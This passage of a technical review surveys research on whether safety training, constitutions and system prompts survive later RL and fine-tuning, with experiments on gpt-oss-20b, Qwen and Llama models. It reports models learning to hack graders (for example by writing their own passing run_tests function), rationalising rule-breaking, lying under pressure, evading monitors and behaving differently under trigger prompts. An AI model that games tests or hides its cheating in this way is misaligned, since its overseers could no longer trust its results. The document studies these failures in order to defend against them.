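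This character training had three stages. The researchers first trained the model on 25 million tokens of invented documents about an assistant that follows the constitution. They then used context distillation. The model answered questions with the constitution in the developer message, which serves as the system prompt in gpt-oss, and the researchers trained it on the acceptable answers with the constitution removed. Finally, they ran 60 steps of RL, rewarding answers that a judge found helpful and consistent with the rules.

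The character-trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They also gave seriously harmful answers to at most 1.4% of harmful requests written in one particular style, compared with 8.1% for the original model. No model gave harmful answers when the same requests were in plain language.

The opposing RL then rewarded full answers to harmful requests in the special style and penalized full answers to the same requests in plain language. Without character training, the rate of harmful answers to new requests in that style rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps, while with character training it reached 60%. By 120 steps the rates were nearly equal, at 92% for the original model and between 85% and 91% for the character-trained ones.

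The rule against harm does not seem to have caused the delay. A model trained on the same constitution without that rule reached 59% after 60 steps, and it too had started from a rate below 1%. The low starting rate could explain part of the delay, because Reflection's formula implies that RL takes longer to strengthen a behavior that is rare at first.

By the end of the RL, before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a crime was not violent. The figure was 34% for the original model after the same RL. Written reasoning may not reveal what determined an answer, but it shows that the rules were still available to the model.

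Khursheed and colleagues tried to repair 12 models after 60 steps of opposing RL by putting the constitution back in the developer message, along with an instruction to consider the rules while reasoning. Harmful answers became less frequent in all 12, but most of the damage remained. The researchers also tried beginning the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking its constitution. Compared with a neutral opening sentence, this changed the outcome for 677 of 3,458 combinations of model and request. The model refused instead of answering in 524 of these and answered instead of refusing in the other 153, a net improvement of about 11 percentage points.

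The prompt therefore still had an effect, but it no longer produced compliance. The experiment can't show whether opposing RL weakened the prompt's effect itself, because the models gave almost no harmful answers before that training.

A second experiment used coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. After 50 steps of RL on these tasks, gpt-oss-20b cheated on 38% of the impossible programming problems in one test, up from 3%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, despite the rule against gaming evaluations. On a set of software repair problems, AI monitors caught fewer cheats by the character-trained models than by the original model, mostly because the models cheated on different problems.

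### What survived the opposing reward

Some of the training lasted. The models still refused most harmful requests in plain language, as the reward had encouraged them to do. The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of opposing RL, though in one run the model chose the listed cheeses only 46% of the time. After the RL on harmful requests, the original model lied more under pressure, but the character-trained ones lied only slightly more.

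The rule against gaming evaluations also still reduced cheating outside programming. After the same RL on coding tasks, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with easily exploited scoring rules. Anyone testing only these writing tasks might have concluded that the rule still held.

*RL creates split personas*, a forum post with no new experiments, argues that a model rewarded for cheating learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in situations like the one rewarded. In this account, other training tasks undo most of the general lesson but do not test the specific one, so it remains. The post also predicts that models with stronger character training will rationalize more, because RL can more easily produce an excuse for breaking a rule than an open rejection of it. The results from Khursheed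 and colleagues fit both claims but do not rule out other explanations.

### Does the reward explain the evidence for persistence?

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. The researchers trained versions of Claude on documents about the company's constitution and on stories of AI systems that act in line with it. In a fictional scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, a large set of such documents reduced the rate from 65% to 19%. In their experiments, the benefits of better alignment data did not shrink during later RL, and the models' behavior continued to improve.

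But behavior also improved during RL in the comparison run without the added alignment training, so the RL itself probably favored good behavior. Khursheed and colleagues describe it as harmlessness RL. Kutasov and colleagues therefore show that constitution training can last through RL that favors the same behavior, which is a much easier test than RL that rewards breaking the rules.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested persistence in another way in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They did an ordinary RL run with a small amount of added data that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model given the same amount of RL without this data.

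Prompts that asked for harmful behavior affected this model less than the comparison model, while prompts that asked for helpful health advice improved both models about equally. The training made harmful prompts less effective without making the model ignore prompts in general, which is useful for a developer.

After later SFT on bad medical advice, the model's health answers also deteriorated somewhat less than a comparison model's, and its behavior outside medicine deteriorated far less. But the comparison model in this test had undergone no RL, so ordinary RL might have given some of the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary for this reason. None of their persistence tests used later RL, so their findings don't contradict the failures in gpt-oss-20b.

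Controls in the gpt-oss-20b study give the clearest test of whether the reward matters, because they changed the reward and kept the model the same. In one control, the researchers replaced the specially phrased harmful requests with harmless ones. Harmful answers in that style then rose only to about 8%, the original model's starting level, compared with 60% under the opposing reward. This still removed most of the small safety improvement that character training had produced in that style.

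In another control, two character-trained models were trained with RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks whose tests they could not edit. One had learned a version of the constitution that presented the rules as simply assigned, and the other a version that justified them by loyalty to America. The table compares this control with RL on tasks that rewarded cheating. Cheating is the share of impossible programming problems on which the model cheated, and lying is how often it lied on a test that pressures it to say something false.

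| Model | Cheating after ordinary coding RL | Cheating after RL that rewarded it | Lying before coding RL | Lying after ordinary coding RL | Lying after RL that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Rules based on loyalty | 6.4% | 13% | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Cheating was much more common when the reward encouraged it, at least in the first model. Lying increased in both models even after ordinary coding RL, which did not obviously reward it. The preference for American companies also fell after this training, to 59.5% in the first model and 77.0% in the second. These controls were single runs, and results after RL that rewarded cheating varied considerably between repeats, so the difference between 52% and 13% may not come from the constitutions.

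The RL reward therefore explains the largest failures but not the smaller losses, so a developer can't assume that a behavior is safe because no part of the reward opposes it. The studies also differ in their models and training methods. Khursheed and colleagues used one 20-billion-parameter model, trained it with LoRA throughout, and made their reward for harmful answers deliberately artificial.

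Explaining the rules did not protect them either in the gpt-oss-20b study, where the version of the constitution that gave a reason for each rule did no better overall than the versions that gave none. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that examples with good ethical reasoning worked much better than examples of good behavior alone. In one comparison, misaligned behavior fell from 22% to 15% with ordinary examples and to about 3% with the best reasoned ones.

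### Rewarding the behavior during RL

One way to counter the reward's effect is to reward the behavior as well. Khursheed and colleagues had a judge score answers to the other prompts in the mix for consistency with the constitution, while still rewarding harmful answers to the specially phrased harmful requests. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to requests phrased this way after 60 steps.

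| | Other prompts rewarded for helpfulness | Other prompts rewarded for following the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | 67% |
| Character-trained models | 60% | 16% to 32% |

Character training and the constitution reward worked best together, but they only delayed the increase. In the six runs that continued to 120 steps, the rate had reached 57% to 73% by the end (last cell).

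Rewarding the constitution helped even less with cheating on code. The researchers added constitution questions, including some about not gaming a metric, to the RL that rewarded cheating. These questions made up about a quarter of the training text. When programming with tools, the models cheated on impossible problems at least as often as when the added material was ordinary chat. The questions did reduce cheating on the short writing tasks, which resembled them more closely. The two models cheated on 26% and 24% of those tasks, compared with 37% for both with ordinary chat.

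This suggests that a developer should reward following a rule in the same tasks where breaking it might earn the model more reward. The pharmacy, for example, could include questions about doses in its refund conversations and give no reward for an otherwise correct refund if the model names a dose. A separate set of safety questions would be less likely to help.

Reflection trains its model, Beam, to keep its identity as an AI assistant trained by Reflection whatever a system prompt or user says, and it rewards this behavior directly in RL. It first added a small set of identity examples to SFT, half with Beam's default system prompt and half with a generic one, to keep the identity from becoming tied to a single prompt. RL then used both ordinary questions about the model's identity and deliberate attempts to change it, and a judge scored the answers.

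This approach helps behavior persist. For behavior that should depend on the prompt, Reflection used a different task. It added a checkable requirement to a user's request, placing it in the developer message 70% of the time and in the user's message otherwise. A response earned a reward only if it passed a program's check and a judge found that it answered the request. With the program's check alone, the model learned to satisfy the requirement without answering the request. Together with other instruction-following tasks, this training raised Beam's score on a separate test, IFBench, by 24.7% during RL.

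Reflection later combined this model with one trained mainly for coding and reasoning. In tests on tasks that mixed features of both kinds of training, models sometimes ignored small prompt changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues. So rewarding a model for following instructions in one part of its training may not make it equally responsive to them everywhere.

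HIPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, builds the system prompt into the objective. It maximizes the user score, with a KL penalty, on the condition that average compliance with the system prompt stays at or above a threshold. The method combines two advantages for each response:

total advantage = user advantage + λ × system-prompt advantage

During training, the weight λ rises when average compliance falls below the threshold, so compliance counts for more. If compliance is above the threshold, λ falls toward zero and training concentrates on the user's request. This resembles keeping a behavioral score above a minimum.

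The researchers set the threshold at 0.70. The table shows average scores, calculated from the published results, for the four smaller models on requests that conflict with the system prompt.

| Training | Follows system prompt | Satisfies user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| SFT on good examples | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| RL on the user score alone | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| RL on the system-prompt score alone | 0.78 | 0.24 |
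| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.56 |

HIPO reached the threshold and still satisfied users much better than the original models did. This is strong evidence that RL for another goal need not weaken compliance with a system prompt, provided the reward also measures it. The result depends on the judge, because a model judged both the training and test responses.

Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B with and without a safety prompt, on requests designed to get around a model's refusals. The last column shows how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests with the prompt. The prompt effect is the reduction in the log-odds of a harmful answer, again calculated from the published rates.

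| Training | Attack success without prompt | Attack success with prompt | Prompt effect in log-odds | Wrong refusals with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 30.6% | 0.76 | 7.6% |
| SFT on good examples | 56.9% | 32.5% | 1.01 | 28.1% |
| HIPO | 42.3% | 22.6% | 0.92 | 8.6% |

SFT produced the largest prompt effect, but its model was the least safe with or without the prompt, and the training made the prompt cause many more wrong refusals. HIPO strengthened the prompt effect somewhat less, but its model was safer without the prompt, and the training barely increased wrong refusals. The size of the prompt effect alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model.

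A threshold on average compliance can also hide serious failures. A model could break a safety rule often but keep its average above 0.70 by following harmless formatting rules almost perfectly. The pharmacy would need a separate threshold for its rule about doses. Because HIPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, a group of responses that all break a rule equally provides no training signal about that rule. The model must already follow the rule some of the time, which is why Reflection used SFT to introduce desired behaviors before reinforcing them.

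The threshold applies only while HIPO is running. Chen and colleagues did not train their models further without it, so their results show how to protect a system prompt during RL, but not whether the protection lasts.

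## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

HIPO keeps a model following its system prompt by having a judge score every response for compliance, so the developer must know in advance which behavior to score. A KL penalty doesn't require that knowledge, because it penalizes any difference from the reference model, including differences nobody thought to test. How much protection it gives depends on its weight and on the prompts used to compute it.

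### The trade between reward and divergence

Most implementations of RL from human preferences include this penalty, according to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model that RL starts from, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same run. With r as the reward, b as the penalty weight and p_ref as the reference model's distribution, the quantity to maximize is again

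average reward under q − b × KL(q ‖ p_ref(· | x))

The best q has a simple form. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/b), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1:

q*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

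−b × KL(q ‖ q*) + b × log Z(x)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*.

Suppose a coding model faces a problem it cannot solve, and in one attempt out of 1,000 it writes code that fools the grader. This exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If b is the weight on the penalty, the optimal probability of the exploit is 0.001 × exp(1/b) / (0.001 × exp(1/b) + 0.999).

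| Penalty weight b | Factor exp(1/b) | Optimal probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | nearly 100% |

Because the factor grows exponentially, a fairly small change in b determines whether the exploit stays rare or becomes dominant. A low weight gives little protection even against exploits that are extremely rare in the reference model. With b at 0.05, an exploit that the reference model would write once in a million attempts appears in 99.8% of attempts at the optimum.

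The outcome is different on problems the model can solve honestly. If the old model solves a problem in 40% of attempts and exploits the grader in 0.1%, the optimum keeps the ratio of 400 correct solutions to each exploit, because both earn the same reward. So the danger is greatest when cheating is the only way to earn the reward.

A real run may stop long before it reaches the optimum. RL can reinforce an exploit only after the model has written it, and a run that samples 50,000 responses will probably never produce an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability. Only the ratio of reward to penalty weight affects the optimum, so a weight of 0.05 can be strict in one project and lax in another.

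### Inputs that the usual penalty does not cover

In practice, as Lambert explains, the program uses the responses that the model writes during training to estimate the divergence between the two models. For each response, it adds up the tokens' log-probabilities under each model and takes the difference between the two totals. The penalty is thus an average over only the inputs in the training run.

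If the pharmacy runs RL on refund requests without its system prompt, the penalty isn't computed on dose questions or on conversations that begin with the safety rule. Keeping the model's refund answers close to its old ones may limit changes elsewhere, but the objective doesn't directly penalize those changes.

The developer can instead compute the penalty on separate inputs with a different system prompt. The table compares three choices. In each, the old model and the model in training receive the same prompt.

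| System prompt used in the penalty | What the penalty holds in place | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The training prompt | Behavior on the new task | Works against the new learning |
| Another prompt, or none | Behavior under that prompt | Leaves the prompt to be preserved uncovered |
| The prompt to be preserved | Prompted behavior | Leaves default behavior uncovered |

If the model trains with the same prompt whose behavior the developer wants to preserve, the penalty that protects the rule also slows improvement on the task. Giving the safety prompt only to the reference model would amount to context distillation.

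A penalty can also preserve the prompt effect exactly without preserving compliance. Suppose the RL run includes every task both with and without the system prompt, with the same rewards and penalty weight in both conditions. At the optimum, exp(r/b), where r is the reward and b is the penalty weight, multiplies both the prompted and the default probability of a response, so it cancels from their ratio and the run preserves the prompt effect.

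For example, suppose a prompt reduces the rate of a rule-breaking response from 10% to 1%, and breaking the rule earns a reward of 1. With b at 0.5, the optimal rates are 45% without the prompt and 7% with it. With b at 0.2, they are 94% and 60%. At both weights the prompt divides the odds of breaking the rule by 11, as it did before training, but at the lower weight the model breaks the rule in most of its answers even with the prompt.

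### Does the penalty reduce forgetting?

On-policy RL seems to cause little forgetting outside its training task even without a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues found almost no forgetting in RL runs that had no explicit KL term. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that of all the policies that always earn a right-or-wrong reward, RL ends at the one closest to the starting model in reverse KL.

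This matches the formula for the optimum. As b shrinks toward zero, q* becomes the reference distribution restricted to the responses with the highest reward. In the idealized case, then, RL without a penalty reaches the same policy as RL with a vanishingly small one. However, the policy closest to the reference that earns the reward can still be a bad one. If the exploit is the only rewarded response, that policy exploits the grader every time.

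Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network on a toy task, telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When the researchers chose the correct labels that required the least divergence from the original network, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL did. This suggests that staying close to the original network matters more than using RL.

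They also compared four methods of training a language model on science questions. The two that used fresh responses from the model itself caused less divergence and less forgetting than the two that used fixed data. Whether a method also trained on wrong answers made little difference.

*Retaining by Doing* tested the penalty directly by running RL on four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using a penalty weight of either 0.05 or zero. The models trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The researchers measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on harder math problems and two safety datasets. Removing the penalty hardly changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

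The source of the training data mattered much more. When Llama-3.1-8B learned general knowledge through SFT on a larger model's answers, its average score on the other tasks fell by 38.5 points, but the score did not fall at all after RL on the same subject. SFT on the model's own correct answers also caused severe forgetting if the researchers generated the answers only once, before training. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, two Qwen models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. A developer who can't run RL might get much of its benefit this way.

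Divergence on the new task again did not fully predict forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B learned general knowledge from a larger model's answers, it diverged more than when it learned from its own (a KL of 48 compared with 39), but it lost fewer points on the other tasks (29 compared with 35).

A model can also forget within the task it is training on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked how often models solved each problem over the course of RL. They split the change in accuracy into attained gain, which is how far each problem's success rate rose from its starting level to its peak, and unrecovered loss, which is how far it has since fallen from that peak. In Qwen3-8B-Base, RL on mathematics without a penalty produced an average gain of 28.2 points and a loss of 17.5, so accuracy improved by only 10.7 points. The share of problems the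 model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell from 77% to 69%.

The researchers then added penalties with weights of 0.001 and 0.01. On mathematics, both penalties reduced the gain but still left more unrecovered loss than replaying the model's earlier correct answers did. On coding, the higher weight kept most problems solvable within 64 attempts, but the model learned much less. At a higher learning rate, the penalty did not reliably prevent training from collapsing.

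Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between coding and math to what the reference model could already do. Before RL, their models solved 81% to 86% of the coding problems at least once in 64 attempts, but only 60% to 77% of the math problems. A fixed reference can preserve a solution the old model already produced, but it doesn't support one the model discovered halfway through RL and may even push the model away from it.

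These findings are compatible because they concern the loss of different abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues and *Retaining by Doing* looked mainly at abilities outside the training task, which on-policy RL hardly damaged, so a penalty had little to prevent. Many of the losses Shen and colleagues measured involved abilities the reference model lacked. The model already shows the behavior a system prompt produces before further training, so a fixed reference is suitable, but the training inputs may never bring that behavior out. None of these experiments measured a system prompt's effect before and after training.

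### Preserving behavior under a different prompt

Zhao and colleagues propose persona-preserving regularization, which trains the model under one prompt and computes the penalty under another. Their theory is that what the model learns under one prompt spreads to others through a shared default persona. If so, preserving that persona should stop the spread while still letting the model learn under the training prompt.

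With p0 as the original model, p1 as the model in training and t as the training prompt, the SFT loss is the average over the data of

−log p1(y | t, x) + KL( p0(· | x) ‖ p1(· | x) )

The model learns the example responses with the training prompt, and the penalty applies to changes in its behavior when there is no system prompt. The researchers trained models to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests, always under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The table shows how often each behavior appeared.

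| Model and behavior | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only when there was no system prompt, but it greatly reduced both behaviors with a wide range of other prompts. Llama still cheated in about a quarter of its answers with those prompts.

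The method also reduced how much behavior trained under one system prompt spread to other prompts. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger such as a random code or a future date as its system prompt. They then asked it questions unrelated to finance. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 57% to 67% of the time with the trigger and 28% to 49% under other prompts. The penalty lowered the rate under other prompts to between 2% and 5%, while the rate with the trigger stayed similar, at 60% to 69%.

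For RL, the method uses the reverse KL divergence:

RL loss under the training prompt + w × average KL( p1(· | x, y) ‖ p0(· | x, y) )

The current model writes the responses y without a system prompt, and the penalty compares its next-token predictions with the original model's at each token of those responses. Reverse KL suits this penalty because it heavily penalizes text the original model almost never wrote, such as a newly discovered exploit.

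Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Each problem included a statement that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The grader accepted the model's own version of this function if it ran without an error, so an empty test received the same reward as a correct solution. They trained the model for 200 updates with 256 responses each, under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. They also tested inoculation, in which the training prompt explained the loophole and instructed the model to pass the evaluation.

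The researchers tested every model on 150 new problems under four prompts. Hacking means the model wrote its own passing test and gave an incorrect solution. The accuracy column averages the published results for the four prompts.

| Training | Accuracy | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, no prompt | Hacking, helpful prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
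| RL without penalty | 44.0% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| RL with ordinary penalty | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RL with inoculation | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| RL with persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a penalty, 45.4% of the answers under the programmer prompt were correct and 49.8% were hacks. The model learned to cheat on nearly every problem it failed to solve, which fits the formula for problems where cheating is the only way to get the reward. The ordinary penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. Inoculation gave only partial protection and, on average, did not improve accuracy. The persona-preserving penalty almost eliminated hacking and matched the accuracy of RL without a penalty.

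The evidence on hacking is strong, because rates of 42% to 55% fell to nearly zero under all four prompts, but the evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The average accuracy gain was less than five points, while the standard deviation between runs with the same prompt was as high as 6.3 points. Sampling error alone is about four points for a single test of 150 problems.

The comparison with the ordinary penalty is also somewhat uneven, because the researchers report results for that penalty at only one weight, 0.05, but tried four weights for their own method. At their method's lowest weight, 0.01, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the same four prompts, and higher weights mainly reduced accuracy. The ordinary penalty might also have preserved more accuracy at a lower weight. In *Retaining by Doing*, a weight of 0.05 barely affected learning in most settings, though the tasks and rewards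 were different.

The new penalty stopped hacking even under the training prompt, which is surprising because in SFT it left the trained behavior under that prompt intact. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SFT demonstrates the behavior in every example, whereas in RL the model has to discover it. If the penalty keeps the exploit rare, the model seldom samples it and RL has little to reinforce. That could also explain why the ordinary penalty worked. A correct answer or a successful hack earned 3 points, and at a weight of 0.05 the formula would still put almost all the probability on the exploit wherever the model had no honest solution. The penalties may therefore have delayed the exploit, and the results don't show what would happen in a much longer run.

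After RL without a penalty, the system prompt forbidding hacking made almost no difference: the hacking rate was 53.6%, compared with 54.7% under the helpful prompt. The original model never hacked under any of these prompts, so we can't tell whether RL weakened the prohibition's effect or the model never responded to it. After RL with the lowest weight of the new penalty, a prompt that explained and encouraged the exploit still produced hacking in 7.6% of answers, and higher weights reduced this rate.

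### A safety prompt as the reference

Zhao and colleagues always preserved the model's default behavior. This worked because the original model behaved well by default, with no hacking and presumably few goblins. The pharmacy's original model, however, usually named a dose unless the safety rule was present, so preserving its default would protect the unsafe behavior and not the safe one.

Replacing the default with a safety prompt s gives the penalty

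w × KL( p1(· | s, x) ‖ p0(· | s, x) )

This protects prompted behavior directly, but only on the inputs the penalty covers, so the pharmacy would need to include dose questions. It wouldn't have to write answers, because the old model's probabilities serve as the target.

Dose questions would also need to make up a sizable share of the inputs on which the penalty is computed. When a model goes from naming a dose 1% of the time to 50%, its reverse KL on those questions is about 1.61. If only one input in 100 is a dose question and nothing else changes, the average over all inputs is about 0.016. At a weight of 0.05, this lowers the reward by less than a thousandth of a point, while a single correct refund adds a full point.

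The pharmacy could leave the safety prompt out of its refund training and use it only in the penalty. This would follow the advice of Lyu and colleagues while checking the prompt's effect throughout training. If the penalty covered dose questions but not refunds, the model could still get better at refunds with the prompt in place.

The model's default behavior could still change unless the pharmacy added a second penalty computed without the prompt. That might matter to its pharmacists, who use the model without the safety rule. In the RL version, the model must write extra responses during training for each penalty, and both models must evaluate them, so covering many prompts would take a lot of compute.

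The experiment with trigger prompts gives some reason for optimism, because one model could behave very differently under different prompts while a penalty protected one of those behaviors. But the penalty protected the model's default behavior while training taught it a new behavior under the trigger prompt. Nobody seems to have tested whether the method preserves the effect of an existing safety prompt.

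### Penalizing only the tokens that matter for safety

A penalty can also cover only some tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose PACT, an SFT method that keeps the model close to the reference only on tokens associated with refusal. To find these tokens, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write safe answers to harmful questions. At each position, they compared the probability it gave every possible next token with the probability from the base model, which had not learned to refuse. They chose the 50 tokens with the largest average increase over the base model as the safety tokens. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

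These tokens seem to influence refusal. When the researchers made all 50 more likely in the base model, without any training, its attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the tokens raised the rate to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect.

The training loss is

SFT loss + 3 × KL( reference on safety tokens ‖ trained model on safety tokens )

PACT gives the most weight to the tokens whose probability differed most between the two original models. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model's input includes the request and the first words of that answer, which may make the model less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in a second prediction, which the reference model makes from the answer so far without the user's request. This second prediction makes up about 27% to 73% of the mixture early in the answer and less later on.

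In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones. When the task was math problems, HarmBench attacks succeeded 94.5% of the time after SFT and 29.5% with PACT, compared with 7.0% for the original model. Math accuracy was about 81% with or without PACT. When the task was news classification, the attack success rate was 95.0% after SFT and 13.5% with PACT. PACT therefore prevented most of the loss of safety, but not all of it.

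The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time on the news task. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Penalty | Attack success on HarmBench | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Weighted by importance | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Second prediction without the user's request | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Smaller share for it later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

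On this test, most of the improvement came from changing the reference model's input, and restricting the penalty to safety tokens made only a small difference. As with persona-preserving regularization, the models' input during the penalty calculation seems to matter at least as much as the penalty's form.

PACT has helped mainly when the training data includes harmful examples, and it looks less useful when the data is harmless. After SFT on news examples alone, attack success was 8.0%, barely above the original 7.0%. PACT lowered it to 6.0%, but news accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.6%. All its tests measured default refusals.

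A developer could adapt the token search to a system prompt by comparing one model with and without the prompt, instead of a chat model with its base model. The average difference in each token's probability would then show which words the prompt affects most. This might work for a prompt that makes refusals more likely, because refusals tend to begin with the same few words. It would be harder for the pharmacy's rule, because a model can break it with any number followed by a unit, and the same numbers appear in harmless answers about prices and delivery dates.

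## Distilling the prompt into the weights before later training

A KL penalty computed under the safety prompt requires the original model, the prompt and extra responses throughout later training. Context distillation instead trains the model beforehand to behave without the prompt as it did with it, so the behavior becomes part of the model's default. Researchers have studied how well this new default withstands later training much less than they have studied the distillation itself.

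### A teacher with the prompt and a student without it

Context distillation usually starts with two copies of the same model. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, receives the system prompt before every question, while the student receives only the question. The pharmacy would collect customer questions, including many about doses, and have the teacher compute its next-token probabilities for each answer. Training then adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities match the teacher's. The pharmacy doesn't have to write any answers, because the teacher supplies the targets.

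With p0 as the original model, p1 as the student and s as the prompt, the basic loss is the average over questions x of

KL( p0(· | s, x) ‖ p1(· | x) )

Before training, the teacher and student differ only in the prompt, so the loss equals the average of the prompt effect, D, over the prompted model's responses. The pharmacy's original model names a dose 1% of the time with the prompt and 60% without it, which gives a starting loss of about 0.86. On questions where the prompt changes nothing, the loss is zero, so the student learns nothing from them.

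*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) introduced the method. Its prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt's 4,600 words filled more than half of the models' 8,192-token context window. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would have freed that space, but it would have had a different effect from prompting. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning it on that list would not make it predict 64 at the start of a new text.

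The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the researchers' tests. Human raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which the researchers considered weak evidence that distillation loses something. They also warned that a prompt's benefits might not carry over easily once developers retrain a model for other tasks.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, gave the teacher and student separate templates, so the student's prompt could still include a short version of the instructions. The teacher could also reason in writing before answering, while the student learned to give only the final answer. On ten language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers, their 11-billion-parameter model got 43.4 with full instructions and 9.0 without them. After distillation it got 34.7 without instructions, closing about three quarters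 of the gap with inputs one eleventh as long.

In *Prompt Baking*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) trained a LoRA correction on responses that the prompted model had written. Training often took as little as five minutes. When the prompt contained worked examples, the distilled model came within 1.4 points of the prompted one on six benchmarks. Stopping training early produced a weaker effect, so a model partly distilled from a prompt to always be sad wrote moderately sad answers. Distilled personas also stayed nearly constant over long conversations, while prompted ones faded, but this result doesn't show whether distilled personas survive further training.

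### Learning from the student's own answers

In *Prompt Baking*, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, which may begin in ways the teacher's never did. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, address this by having the student write the training responses. Each step of their method, OPCD, works as follows:

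1. The student answers a question without the prompt.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities at each token of that answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token.

For a response y of length T written by the student, the loss is

(1/T) × Σ KL( p1(· | x, earlier tokens of y) ‖ p0(· | s, x, earlier tokens of y) )

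where the sum runs over the response's tokens. If the pharmacy's student begins an answer with "The usual dose is", the teacher can show at that point how a model with the safety rule would continue. In the older method, the student might never see a correction for this opening, because the prompted teacher almost never writes it.

OPCD also differs from the older methods in using reverse rather than forward KL divergence, so it mainly penalizes responses to which the teacher assigns low probability.

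Ye and colleagues tested the method with a medical prompt and a safety prompt that other researchers had optimized for those tasks. The table gives accuracy on the safety task.

| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Distilled from teacher's answers | Distilled with OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

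In this task, the model reads a text and answers yes or no to whether it is offensive or hateful, so the task measures classification rather than refusal. A model could classify every text correctly and still write hateful text on request. Similarly, the fine-tuned models in the probe study still recognized harmful requests that they went on to answer.

The 30.7% score is also oddly low, since random guessing would score about 50%. Perhaps the scoring program could not parse many of the answers. The safety prompt repeats the required answer format, so part of its benefit may come from making the answers parseable. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same task with a different optimized prompt, and the model scored 60.8% without the prompt and 74.1% with it. The large gain in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence about safety.

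### How a student can outperform its teacher

The Llama-3.2-3B student scored about 83%, while its teacher scored 69.5%. A student that matched its teacher exactly would have had the same accuracy, so this one differs from its teacher in ways that happened to help on this test.

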